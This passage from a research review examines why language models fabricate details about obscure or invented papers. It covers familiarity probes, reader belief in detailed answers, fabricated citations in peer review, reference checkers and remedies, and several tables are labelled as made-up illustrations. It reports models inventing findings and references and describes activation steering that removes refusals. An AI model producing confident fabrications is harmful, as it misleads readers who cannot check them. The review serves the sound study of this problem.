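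Ferrando and colleagues had a similar difficulty. In an earlier Gemma chat model, the best feature they found for separating right answers from wrong ones had an AUROC of only 0.73. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues more generally that internal states mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness. A model that combines things it has learnt about Lewandowski into a false statement still draws on stored knowledge, so its hidden state may resemble the one it has when making a true statement.

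Correctness may be easier to predict from the hidden state in some models than in others. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared probes of the hidden state with predictions from the question's text, such as its length, topic and any year it mentions. On Kazei's own set of 784 questions, the hidden state improved predictions for Qwen3 1.7B by at most 3 percentage points. On two standard trivia sets, the improvement for Llama 3.2 3B was 21 to 25 points, more than five times Qwen's on one set and more than twice Qwen's on the other. Kazei points out that Meta had trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly. That training could have made the difference between knowing and guessing easier to detect, though Kazei did not test this.

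Familiarity also helps predict errors when the subjects vary widely in fame. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve models on 1,200 real Polish names, divided into ten groups by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. Bielik 11B correctly answered 6% of the questions about people in the least viewed group and 68% in the most viewed, and the familiarity probe predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.76. The signal can indicate that a model knows little about an obscure person, but it is much less useful for finding false claims in a description of a famous one.

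The second study also supports the idea that familiarity comes from training text. The rank correlation between the familiarity score and page views was 0.35 to 0.57 in the Bielik models, but at most 0.11 in Gemma 4 and Qwen3, which were not specifically adapted to Polish. It was 0.10 in Mistral NeMo and 0.28 in PLLuM-12B, a version of Mistral NeMo that received further training on Polish text.

### Turning refusals on and off

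The familiarity signal almost never led the Bielik models to refuse or hedge. In 2,520 answers, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged reply. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but Gemma 4 12B received the same prompts and declined to answer all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones and seven of the famous ones.

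Brzezinka ran a steering experiment on Gemma 4 12B because it sometimes declines to answer. The steering direction was the difference between the model's average hidden state for famous athletes and its average for obscure and invented ones. Pushing the hidden state towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent, invented biographies instead. Random pushes of the same size produced no refusals and made the text incoherent.

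This is stronger evidence than the Wilson Brown example because the push had a large effect in both directions and on 126 athletes. But the researcher derived the direction from the same athletes he tested it on. He also applied the push throughout the answer, whereas a name in a question affects the answer through the question's hidden states. The experiment shows that changing familiarity can turn refusals on and off, but not that familiarity normally determines whether the model refuses.

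Other things clearly also affect refusal. When the second study used a wider range of names, Gemma 4 12B declined to answer between 52% and 64% of questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of questions about real cities. Brzezinka interprets this as special caution about biographies. So a famous author's name in a question about a paper might not have the same effect as a famous athlete's name in a question about the athlete.

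Kazei's steering results suggest that refusal is partly separate from knowledge. Steering Qwen3 1.7B away from refusal turned most of its refusals into fabricated answers but left its correct answers intact. Steering it towards refusal made its fabricated answers open like refusals, often with "As", but only about a third went on to decline, so counting only the opening words would greatly overestimate the effect. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its hidden states, made it decline just as often.

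These differences matter when choosing a model for a test of cues. If a model never declines to answer, a famous name cannot make it decline less often, even if the name changes its familiarity signal. The name could still change the confidence or detail of the answer, and those would be the only effects to look for.

### Venues and dates

None of these experiments added or removed a venue or a date while keeping the rest of the question the same. Ferrando and colleagues compared different names, as did Lindsey and colleagues. Zhong and colleagues gave the title and year of every paper. Brzezinka kept the names the same and changed only the language or wording of the question.

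The years named in Kazei's test questions may have influenced refusals. Qwen3 1.7B declined 147 of the 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. Nearly all questions about such events name a year. Kazei concludes that the sign of a recent date triggers refusal, rather than the model's uncertainty about the answer. If so, giving 2026 as the year of Tarnbeck's paper could make a model more cautious, while giving 2014 might not. Asking the same questions with and without the year would test this.

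Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, studied authors, venues and years as parts of references that the models wrote, not as cues in a question. For references written by Qwen2.5 32B, they fitted a separate probe for each field to predict whether that field was wrong. The probes predicted errors well in their own fields (AUROC 0.81 to 0.92) but were close to chance on the others (0.46 to 0.59).

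Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in different fields differently. This may be right, but a probe fitted to the tokens of authors' names could also fail on years just because digits produce very different hidden states. In the first Bielik study, changing the prompt from "Who is" to "What is" was enough to make probes do worse, and a probe fitted to writers recovered to an AUROC of at least 0.999 on cities once both used the same wording.

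The researchers also altered small groups of neurons linked to errors in each field of a reference. Suppressing the neurons linked to author errors raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%, but suppressing those linked to venue errors lowered venue accuracy from 41.2% to 35.1%, the same result as suppressing random neurons. Each condition had only about 100 references, so differences of six points could easily be due to chance. Amplifying the neurons linked to title errors had a much clearer effect, cutting the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 4.7%.

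### Connecting familiarity to partial cues

An experiment could combine these measurements with the eight versions of a question. It would need an open model that sometimes declines to answer, such as Gemma 4 12B, and a familiarity probe fitted to researchers and journals that are not in the test. The experimenter would record the probe's score at the last token of each question, then let the model answer.

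For an invented paper, changing only the name within a phrase would be safer than comparing the score with and without an author, because adding a phrase changes the wording, and the Bielik results show that wording can affect a probe. The experimenter could swap Tarnbeck for a prominent ecologist, as before, or an invented journal for the *Journal of Ecology*. If familiarity encourages fabrication, the famous author should raise both the familiarity score and the number of fabricated findings. A famous journal might do the same. A year is harder to test this way because every recent year is familiar, so the experimenter would have to compare different years, or a year with a vague phrase such as "some years ago".

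*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that two recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognise 14–20% of made-up names as specific people. The test therefore needs a separate baseline for invented names, and it should use dozens of invented surnames in case the model treats Tarnbeck as familiar.

A rise in both the score and the fabrication rate would only be a correlation. To test for a cause, the experimenter could keep the famous name in the question but lower the familiarity signal on its tokens to the level typical of the invented surnames. Suppose the model fabricates findings for 40 of 100 papers attributed to unknown authors and for 60 of the same papers attributed to famous ones. If lowering the signal brings the 60 down to 45, familiarity accounts for about 15 of the 20 extra fabrications. The other five might come from the famous author's associations,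 which would remain. Random changes of the same size should leave the figure close to 60. The experimenter should alter only the question's hidden states, not the answer's, because the aim is to reproduce the name's own effect.

Testing the model on real papers would show whether the familiarity signal also helps recall, but the experimenter would need a strict rule for what counts as knowledge. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) uses such a rule to test how well 36 models know particular people. Its prompt gives a name and a short description, and a reply counts as recognition only if it contains a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess or derive from the description. By this rule, a correct growth rate from a real lichen paper would count, but a volume number that follows from the journal and year would not. If lowering the familiarity signal removes correct findings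 as well as invented ones, suppressing it would also stop the model from reporting some of what it knows.

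## Whether added detail makes readers believe a fabricated answer

A cue can make a fabricated answer more convincing without making the model more confident. Someone who reads "Tarnbeck surveyed 62 roofs" cannot see that the model gave that number a low probability, and may take the exact figure as a sign that it came from the paper. Experimenters therefore have to measure readers' belief separately from the model's confidence, by asking readers how likely the answer is to be right.

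### Measuring what readers believe

One way to test whether added detail makes readers believe a fabricated answer is to show them 60 findings from real papers and 60 fabricated ones, each at three levels of detail. For Tarnbeck's paper, the shortest version would report only that lichen spreads faster on north-facing roofs. The next would add the number of roofs and the length of the survey, and the longest would add the growth rates. Making the shorter versions by cutting the longest one keeps the central claim the same.

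Each reader should see a finding at only one level of detail, and should not look anything up. Whatever level of detail they saw, all readers should rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the paper reported faster growth on north-facing roofs. The table gives made-up results.

| Level of detail | Mean belief in real findings | Mean belief in fabricated findings |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 58 | 48 |
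| Medium | 66 | 57 |
| High | 74 | 65 |

Here the details raise readers' belief in real findings by 16 points and in fabricated ones by 17, so readers are no better at telling the two apart. The details would have helped if they had lowered belief in the fabricated findings. The AUROC can summarise how well readers distinguish real findings from fabricated ones, as it does for models.

A fourth version that replaced the details with general remarks about moisture and shade would show whether length alone has the same effect. Because the test gives real and fabricated findings the same amount of detail, it cannot show whether readers are right to trust detail in ordinary use. That depends on whether a model's correct answers are usually more detailed than its fabricated ones.

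### The conjunction fallacy

The more an answer commits to, the less likely it is that all of it is right. For any two claims A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

P(B | A), the probability of B if A is true, is at most 1. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a paper reported faster growth on north-facing roofs and, if it did, a 10% chance that it surveyed 62 roofs. The chance of both is 3%.

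People often judge a claim more probable when it includes more detail. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by how well a description fits, and feminism fits Linda better than banking does.

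Changing the question made the error less common but did not eliminate it. In one group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely when the alternative was a bank teller who might or might not be a feminist. In another, 56% preferred to bet on the feminist bank teller. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error.

A chatbot user usually sees one answer, without a vaguer version to compare it with. Similarly, in some of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, separate groups judged the vague and detailed versions of an event. In two of these, people judged the detailed version more likely. One group of students gave an average probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people the following year, while another group gave 3.1% to a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood. One group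 of professional forecasters gave 0.14% to a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, while another gave 0.47% to a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break.

To persuade readers, added detail has to fit the rest of the story. When asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students wrongly thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made this error when the man over 55 was someone else in the survey. By analogy, growth rates that agree with Tarnbeck's finding should do more to make the finding believable than the colour of the surveyors' van. Tversky and Kahneman compare the effect to a lawyer who makes a case more convincing by guessing at a motive, although each guess can only make the whole account less probable.

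### Did people misunderstand the question?

Critics have argued that many participants had understood the question differently, rather than reasoning badly. According to *From is to ought, and back*, they might have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, "and" to mean "or", or "probable" to mean something other than mathematical probability.

Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out the first of these. They had another group rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, which gave participants no reason to think that "bank teller" excluded feminists. Still, 82% of them rated the longer statement as more probable.

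A more serious problem is that people may not take "probable" in its mathematical sense. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) had 18 students in Munich rank the statements about Linda and then explain "probability" to an imaginary non-native speaker of German. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". A different group of 20 estimated how many of 200 women were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and none of them gave a higher number for feminist bank tellers. Across the Linda studies that Hertwig and Gigerenzer reviewed, including their own, the median error rate was 87% when people ranked probabilities and 17% when they estimated numbers. They think the switch from ranking to estimating accounts for about 30 points of that difference, and the word "probability" for much of the rest.

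The dispute has continued since a 2001 experiment that Hertwig and Kahneman designed with a third psychologist to settle it. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated that experiment in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They concluded that estimating numbers does not eliminate the error where it occurs, and that ambiguous wording does not explain it. However, one of the descriptions, of a man called James, produced no error in the first place.

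The dispute is a reason to measure belief in more than one way when testing fabricated answers. Readers who call a detailed answer probable may mean only that it makes a plausible story. An experimenter could also ask them how many of 100 such answers would be right, or pay them for correctly telling real findings from fabricated ones.

It can also be reasonable to believe a claim more because it comes with details. The conjunction rule compares two claims on the same evidence, but a detailed answer gives the reader extra evidence, since the details may show that the source knows the subject. If a reader thinks a source is equally likely to know a paper or to be bluffing, and people who know a paper give exact figures 60% of the time while bluffers do so 10% of the time, exact figures raise the probability that the source knows it to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. If a model that is fabricating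 gives exact figures 50% of the time, the probability rises only to 55%. These rates are made up, but they show how a habit that works well with people could mislead someone reading a chatbot's answer.

### Trivial details in court

Mock jurors seem to judge witnesses partly by how much detail they give. Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, gave mock jurors conflicting accounts of an accident between a car and a pedestrian. The relative detail of the two accounts influenced how credible they found each witness and how they divided the blame.

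Details can persuade people even when they are irrelevant to the case. Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes an experiment that he and Loftus published in 1989. Students read about a trial in which a prosecution witness identified the defendant as the culprit and a defence witness disagreed. In one version, the defence witness recalled the culprit dropping "a few store items". In another, the witness specified a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi.

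The sweets and the drink had no significant effect unless the prosecution witness admitted not remembering them. In that case, 47% of the students voted to convict when the defence witness was vague, compared with 6% when that witness was specific. The students also judged that the specific witness remembered the culprit's face better.

That may be a poor inference. Bell cites a 1981 study in which people who identified a culprit correctly were less accurate about peripheral details. Minor details also don't reliably affect judgements of honesty, since four later studies by Bell and a colleague found no significant effect.

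If detail persuades readers mainly when they compare answers, a fabricated answer might be most convincing beside an "I don't know". Someone who asked two chatbots about Tarnbeck's paper could conclude that the one that gave growth rates remembered it better. An experimenter could test this by showing readers the same fabrication alone, beside a vague answer, and beside an "I don't know".

### Longer explanations and readers' confidence

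*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) directly measured how much readers believed language models' answers. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions.

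The researchers varied the length and stated confidence of the explanations for 179 of the participants. The models wrote long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, and short ones, with a median of 24 to 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. Each length had versions worded as unsure, somewhat sure and sure. The researchers spread the versions evenly over the questions, so a difference between versions could not be due to some having harder questions.

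Steyvers and colleagues found that readers had the most confidence in answers with long explanations, less in answers with short ones, and the least in answers with none. The Bayes factor for the difference between long and short explanations was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as probable if the two differed in their effect as if they did not. The Bayes factor for the difference between short explanations and none was more than 100.

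The extra words did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. The made-up table above shows the same pattern for detail instead of length.

Readers were also poor judges of the models' ordinary explanations, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. Confidence computed from the models' token probabilities did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out some of the information in those probabilities. Readers also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82% of their answers matched the model's. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

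These results are only indirect evidence about the effect of invented detail. A longer explanation usually contains more reasoning, and readers may respond differently to an argument than to an unsupported figure such as 62 roofs. The models are also old, and newer ones may write explanations that affect readers differently. More certain wording strongly raised readers' confidence in the experiment, so a test of detail has to keep the amount of hedging the same at every level of detail.

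*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports that material meant to help people check claims can leave them confident in their mistakes. Participants judged claims with a model's explanation, retrieved text, both, or no help. Those with no help had low confidence throughout. The others' confidence averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when they were wrong. Retrieved text produced more confidence than explanations did, whether the judgement was right or wrong. An invented reference might gain some of the same authority, but the effect could be weaker because the reader gets a source to look up and no text to read.

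### Fabricated references that reviewers missed

Some fabricated references have passed expert review. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified 100 of them from 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference where three to five experts review each paper. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, had found them by scanning 4,841 of the accepted papers. Ansari classed 66 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details, such as a real group of authors credited with a paper they did not write. Four had working identifiers that led to different papers.

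Ansari argues that the references got through because each was plausible in several ways, for example with a suitable title and a working link. All 100 had features of more than one category, but the coding procedure largely guaranteed this by giving every reference both a primary and a secondary category. Ansari also did the coding alone.

Among the least convincing references, one listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", with a note that a link would follow, and another credited John Smith and Jane Doe. If these passed review, the reviewers probably did not check the references at all, and the detail in the others may have made no difference.

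To show that detail helped fabrications get past reviewers, the study would need to compare detailed fabrications with less detailed ones, including those that reviewers caught. Suppose authors submitted 950 detailed fabricated references and 50 sparse ones, and reviewers missed 10% of each kind. The accepted papers would contain 95 detailed fabrications and 5 sparse ones, so detail would seem to help even though it had no effect.

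Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found references to nonexistent work in 295 of 17,842 papers from three language-processing conference series. Of the 295, 20 were from 2024 and the rest from 2025. The researchers' program flagged only one or two references as suspicious in about two-thirds of the affected papers, while a typical paper cited 39 works. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the false references are hard to notice because they sit among sound ones, an explanation that doesn't depend on how detailed the false references are. Neither their study nor the audit of 111 million references described earlier compares these fabrications with less detailed ones.

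### References that only look complete

A medical study has the same gap, but it offers a little evidence on whether completeness is a useful sign. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive treatment of conditions such as strokes and brain injuries. The models had no web search and were told not to invent anything. Of the 300 references, 85 did not exist. The rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4.

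The researchers describe many of the fabricated references as structurally complete, with plausible authors, recognisable journals and coherent volume and page numbers, but they do not report how many. They say nobody could tell these references from real ones without looking them up. This may well be true, but they did not test it on readers, and the two experts who rated the references checked every one against databases.

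The researchers found that 54% of the fabricated references lacked a DOI or PubMed number, compared with 26% of the others. Based on these figures, about 45% of the references without an identifier were fabricated, compared with 20% of those with one.

Part of this difference comes from combining the models, because DeepSeek-V3 nearly always gave an identifier and seldom fabricated a reference. Grok-4 left identifiers out of 60% of its fabricated references and 48% of the others. For GPT-5.3, the figures were 59% and 36%. Whether a reference has an identifier is therefore only weak evidence of whether it was fabricated. Most of the identifiers given for fabricated references were wrong, but three worked.

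With a small addition, this kind of study could also test how detail affects readers. The researchers could remove the volume, pages and identifier from a random half of the references, then ask the experts to rate how likely each reference was to exist before looking anything up. If the experts gave complete references higher ratings whether or not they were real, that would suggest the added detail made references more believable without helping the experts tell real ones from fabricated ones.

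## Reducing the effect and checking that it has fallen

Readers are poor at spotting invented details, so most remedies try to stop the model from writing them or to catch them before anyone relies on them. The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt that lets the model decline to answer, and the hardest is to train the model further.

### Permission to decline

Giving a model permission not to answer often has little effect on its own. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

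Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, tested a similar instruction, to reply "IDK" when uncertain, on four open models. The questions were about when and where famous people were born and died. A wrong answer scored −1, declining scored 0, and a correct answer scored up to 1, depending on how precise it was. With the instruction, the average score on dates changed by at most 0.04 in three models and rose from −0.03 to 0.12 in the fourth, Gemma 4 31B. The average score on places rose in all four, by 0.02 to 0.12.

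An instruction like this leaves the model to decide what counts as uncertain. If Tarnbeck's name and a journal title make the model more confident, they also make it less likely to use the permission.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a more exact instruction to each benchmark question, which is to answer only if confidence is above a threshold t. The question would also include the scoring rule: a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

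If p is the chance that an answer is right, then:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3, and at 0.9 it is 9. (The paper gives 2 for a threshold of 0.75, which does not match its own formula.)

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate, and a cue can make it too high. Suppose t is 0.75, so a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that sees only the title of an obscure paper has 0.5 confidence in its guess, so it declines and scores 0. When it also sees the author, journal and year, its confidence rises to 0.8, but its chance of being right is 0.4. At 0.8 confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model answers. Its real expected score is 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. If the paper is invented, any finding the model reports loses 3 points.

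A threshold of 0.9 would prevent this mistake, but the model would also withhold answers that really had an 80% chance of being right. If a cue raised the model's confidence to 0.95, the answer would still pass the threshold, and the expected loss would be 5 points.

The rule is more promising as a way to train and test models than as an instruction to a model that is already overconfident. Rewarding a model by this rule would penalise the extra answers that cues produce, provided the training questions included misleading cues. An experimenter can also ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the answers the model chooses to give are right as often as each threshold requires. If 80% are right without cues at t = 0.75 but only 50% with three cues, the cues have stopped the model's decision to answer from matching its confidence.

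### Asking whether the paper exists

Another easy remedy is to ask the model in a separate session whether the paper exists, and to ask about its findings only if the answer is yes. This could help with a model like GPT-OSS 20B, which seldom accepted invented entities as real when asked outright, but not with one like Llama 3.1 8B, which showed the opposite pattern.

Models are not very good at judging from memory whether a reference is correct. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, had three models sort physics references into correct ones, real papers with a wrong detail, and invented ones. Without search or worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put 70% in the right category, GPT 5.4 65% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 56%, compared with about a third for random guessing.

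Cues can also affect a model's judgement of whether a paper exists, since the details that lead it to invent findings also make the paper seem real. Giving the model only the title avoids this but makes real papers harder to recognise. Agrawal and colleagues used a stricter check, repeatedly asking the model who wrote the paper, but this would probably reject many obscure real papers.

Even a correct "yes" covers only the paper's existence, so the model needs permission to decline the next question as well.

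### Looking it up

Letting a model search the web helps more than asking it to rely on memory. When Khajavi and colleagues let the same three models search, accuracy rose to 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 74% for GPT 5.4 and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding worked examples helped less.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined chatbots through their web interfaces and found that they did not reliably carry out searches that a user could verify, even when told to look for outside evidence. It is therefore safer to have a separate program run the search and give the model the results.

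A search can also miss a real paper or find a different one with a similar title. Kalai and colleagues point out that under ordinary grading a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing useful. For a question about a paper's findings, the prompt could require the model to quote the passage that reports them. A reader could then check the quotation against the paper, which is much quicker than checking an unsupported claim.

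### Checking each part of a reference

Reference checkers automate the search and compare each field with a database record. CiteCheck, built by Khajavi and colleagues, looks for the closest match in three scholarly databases, then on the web. A language model scores the match from 0 to 10. CiteCheck classifies a reference as correct if it scores at least 7.25, as invented if it scores below 1.25, and as a real paper with a wrong detail if it scores in between.

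CiteCheck classified 88.9% of 792 test references correctly. It did best on invented references, with an F1 score of 98.3 out of 100, compared with 81.7 for references to real papers that had a wrong detail. (F1 combines the share of cases a checker catches with the share of its warnings that are right.) The test was fairly favourable to CiteCheck, because GPT-4o-mini had written all the faulty references and 85% of the original ones linked to arXiv, where papers are easy to find.

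CiteAudit, the checker from Shi and colleagues, labels each reference either real or fake, and counts a real paper cited with the wrong authors as fake. It correctly labelled 96.6% of references in a set with faults the researchers had generated, and 94.9% in a set collected from real manuscripts and other scholarly sources. The table, calculated from their counts, shows the two kinds of error separately.

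| Checker | Genuine references rejected: generated set, real-world set | Faulty references missed: generated set, real-world set |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 4%, 5% | 3%, 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14%, 14% | 25%, 25% |
| GPTZero | 17%, 47% | 28%, 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0%, 48% | 9%, 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94%, 26% | 1%, 25% |

In tests by Shi and colleagues, GPTZero and GPT-5.2 rejected far more genuine references in the real-world set than in the generated set, perhaps because the genuine references in the generated set came from tidy bibliographic files. A checker that does well on clean references may therefore raise many false alarms on a real manuscript. Shi and colleagues argue that their generated faults resemble natural ones because GPTZero missed the same share of both, but that comparison leaves out the genuine references.

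When faulty references are rare, a larger share of a checker's warnings are false alarms. About 14% of the references in the real-world set were faulty, and a quarter of the references CiteAudit flagged were genuine. Suppose instead that 30 of 10,000 references are faulty, close to the rate of invented citations Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv. With the same error rates, CiteAudit would catch about 29 of them and wrongly flag about 510 genuine ones, so only about 5% of its warnings would be right. If 28% of the references were faulty, as in the lists chatbots wrote for Seifi and Seyfi, about 88% of the warnings would be right. CiteAudit is therefore much more useful for checking a chatbot's reference list than for screening published papers.

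Neither program checks what a paper found. If Tarnbeck's paper were real, a reply that cited it correctly and invented the growth rates would pass. A reply that cited a genuine paper could fail if the databases didn't include it, which is most likely for the obscure papers that models also have the least information about.

### Training a model to answer less precisely

A model that is unsure of an exact date may still get the year right. Ellinger and Groh, whose work appeared in November 2026, trained models to give the part of an answer they were sure of. For each question about a famous person, they sampled 20 answers and looked for the most precise value that at least 16 agreed on. They trained the model to answer "1879" if the answers gave different days in that year, and "I don't know" if too few agreed on any value. For training questions on other subjects, they chose the level of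 detail by testing whether the model preferred the right answer to 20 wrong ones.

Their score gives a correct answer more points the further it narrows a 1,000-year range. A correct exact date earns 1 point, and a correct year earns log(1,000)/log(365,000), or 0.54. A wrong exact date loses 1 point, so a model that is certain of the year should give an exact date only if that date has more than a 77% chance of being right (0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54).

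The table gives average scores on dates. The last column shows what the untrained model would have scored if the researchers had shortened its more precise answers to a fixed level of precision, the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the others. They chose the level that scored best on the test itself.

| Model | Before training | After training | Fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
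| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Training improved every model, but it helped Gemma less than cutting every date down to the year did. On places, Gemma's score fell from 0.19 to 0.17, while the other three models improved.

More worryingly, training meant to reduce unsupported detail made Gemma more likely to fabricate answers to kinds of question left out of it. Gemma's share of correct answers to these questions rose from 25% to 36%, but the untrained model did better in comparisons that ranked abstentions above wrong answers. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons that the untrained model won, it had declined to answer and the trained model had answered wrongly. Ellinger and Groh suggest that requiring only 80% agreement may have contributed, but they did not test other levels.

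The method may also leave the effect of cues intact. All four trained models tended to give vaguer answers where the original model had been less confident, as the researchers intended. But if Tarnbeck's name raises a model's confidence without improving its recall, the model's answers may become more precise again. And if a journal title causes the same wrong finding to appear in 16 of 20 samples, training on that agreement would reinforce the error.

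Any detail about an invented paper would be fabricated, even one as vague as "several dozen roofs." The people in the main training set were all prominent, so the results provide little evidence about obscure subjects. Ellinger and Groh warn that trained models may give vaguer answers or abstain more often when asked about under-represented people and regions.

### How often current models fabricate

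Recent models still differ widely in how they respond when they lack an answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions without search. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly; the rest are abstentions and partial answers. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. It also found that, among Anthropic's models, the rate rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, which attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right.

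On a newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the lowest rates in November 2026 were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its results are not directly comparable with those from September.

Based on the published scores, Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, while Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% correctly and 22% wrongly. With no penalty for errors, Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher, with 68 points per 100 questions to Gemini 4 Carbon's 59. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, as in the rule with t = 0.75, Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2. This is not a full test of the rule, because a model that knew about the penalty might have declined more often.

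A model can reach a low hallucination rate by hardly ever attempting questions it might get wrong, however little it knows, so a low rate does not make it useful. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

Developers' own documents show the same trade-off. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong.

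Developers and independent testers can use "hallucination rate" for different measurements, so headline figures need careful reading. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed its published rate for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day in September, and its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said the changes were fixes to reflect the performance of the available models. These rates are far below those from Artificial Analysis, whose measure leaves out every question a model answers correctly.

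There is less evidence about things that do not exist. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise up to a fifth of made-up names. The models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested with search rarely invented details, but all the papers in that test were real. Neither result shows how much a model's fabrication rate changes when a user adds an author or a journal.

### Judging a remedy

To test whether a remedy reduces the effect of cues, the experimenter has to ask the same questions at every cue level with and without the remedy. The eight-version test already lets the model decline, so it is the baseline for any stronger remedy. The table gives made-up results for 100 invented and 100 obscure real papers.

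| | Permission to decline | Threshold of 75% stated | Existence check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented papers with a fabricated finding, no cues | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Invented papers with a fabricated finding, three cues | 70 | 55 | 9 |
| Obscure real papers answered correctly, three cues | 30 | 28 | 12 |

Stating a threshold prevents 15 fabrications at each cue level, reducing them from 20 to 5 without cues and from 70 to 55 with three cues. The model is more cautious but no less sensitive to cues, since three cues still add 50 fabrications. Fabrication is now 11 times as common with three cues as with none, compared with 3.5 times before. An experimenter who tested only questions without cues might think the problem was nearly solved.

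The existence check cuts the effect of the cues from 50 points to 5, but the model loses 18 of its 30 correct answers about obscure papers. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on what people ask. Suppose 130 of 1,000 detailed questions concern nonexistent papers, roughly the share of false presuppositions that Wang and colleagues found in real questions, and the other 870 concern obscure real papers. The check would prevent about 79 fabrications about nonexistent papers and lose about 157 correct answers. It would probably also prevent some fabrications about the real papers, so the experimenter needs to count those before deciding whether to use it.

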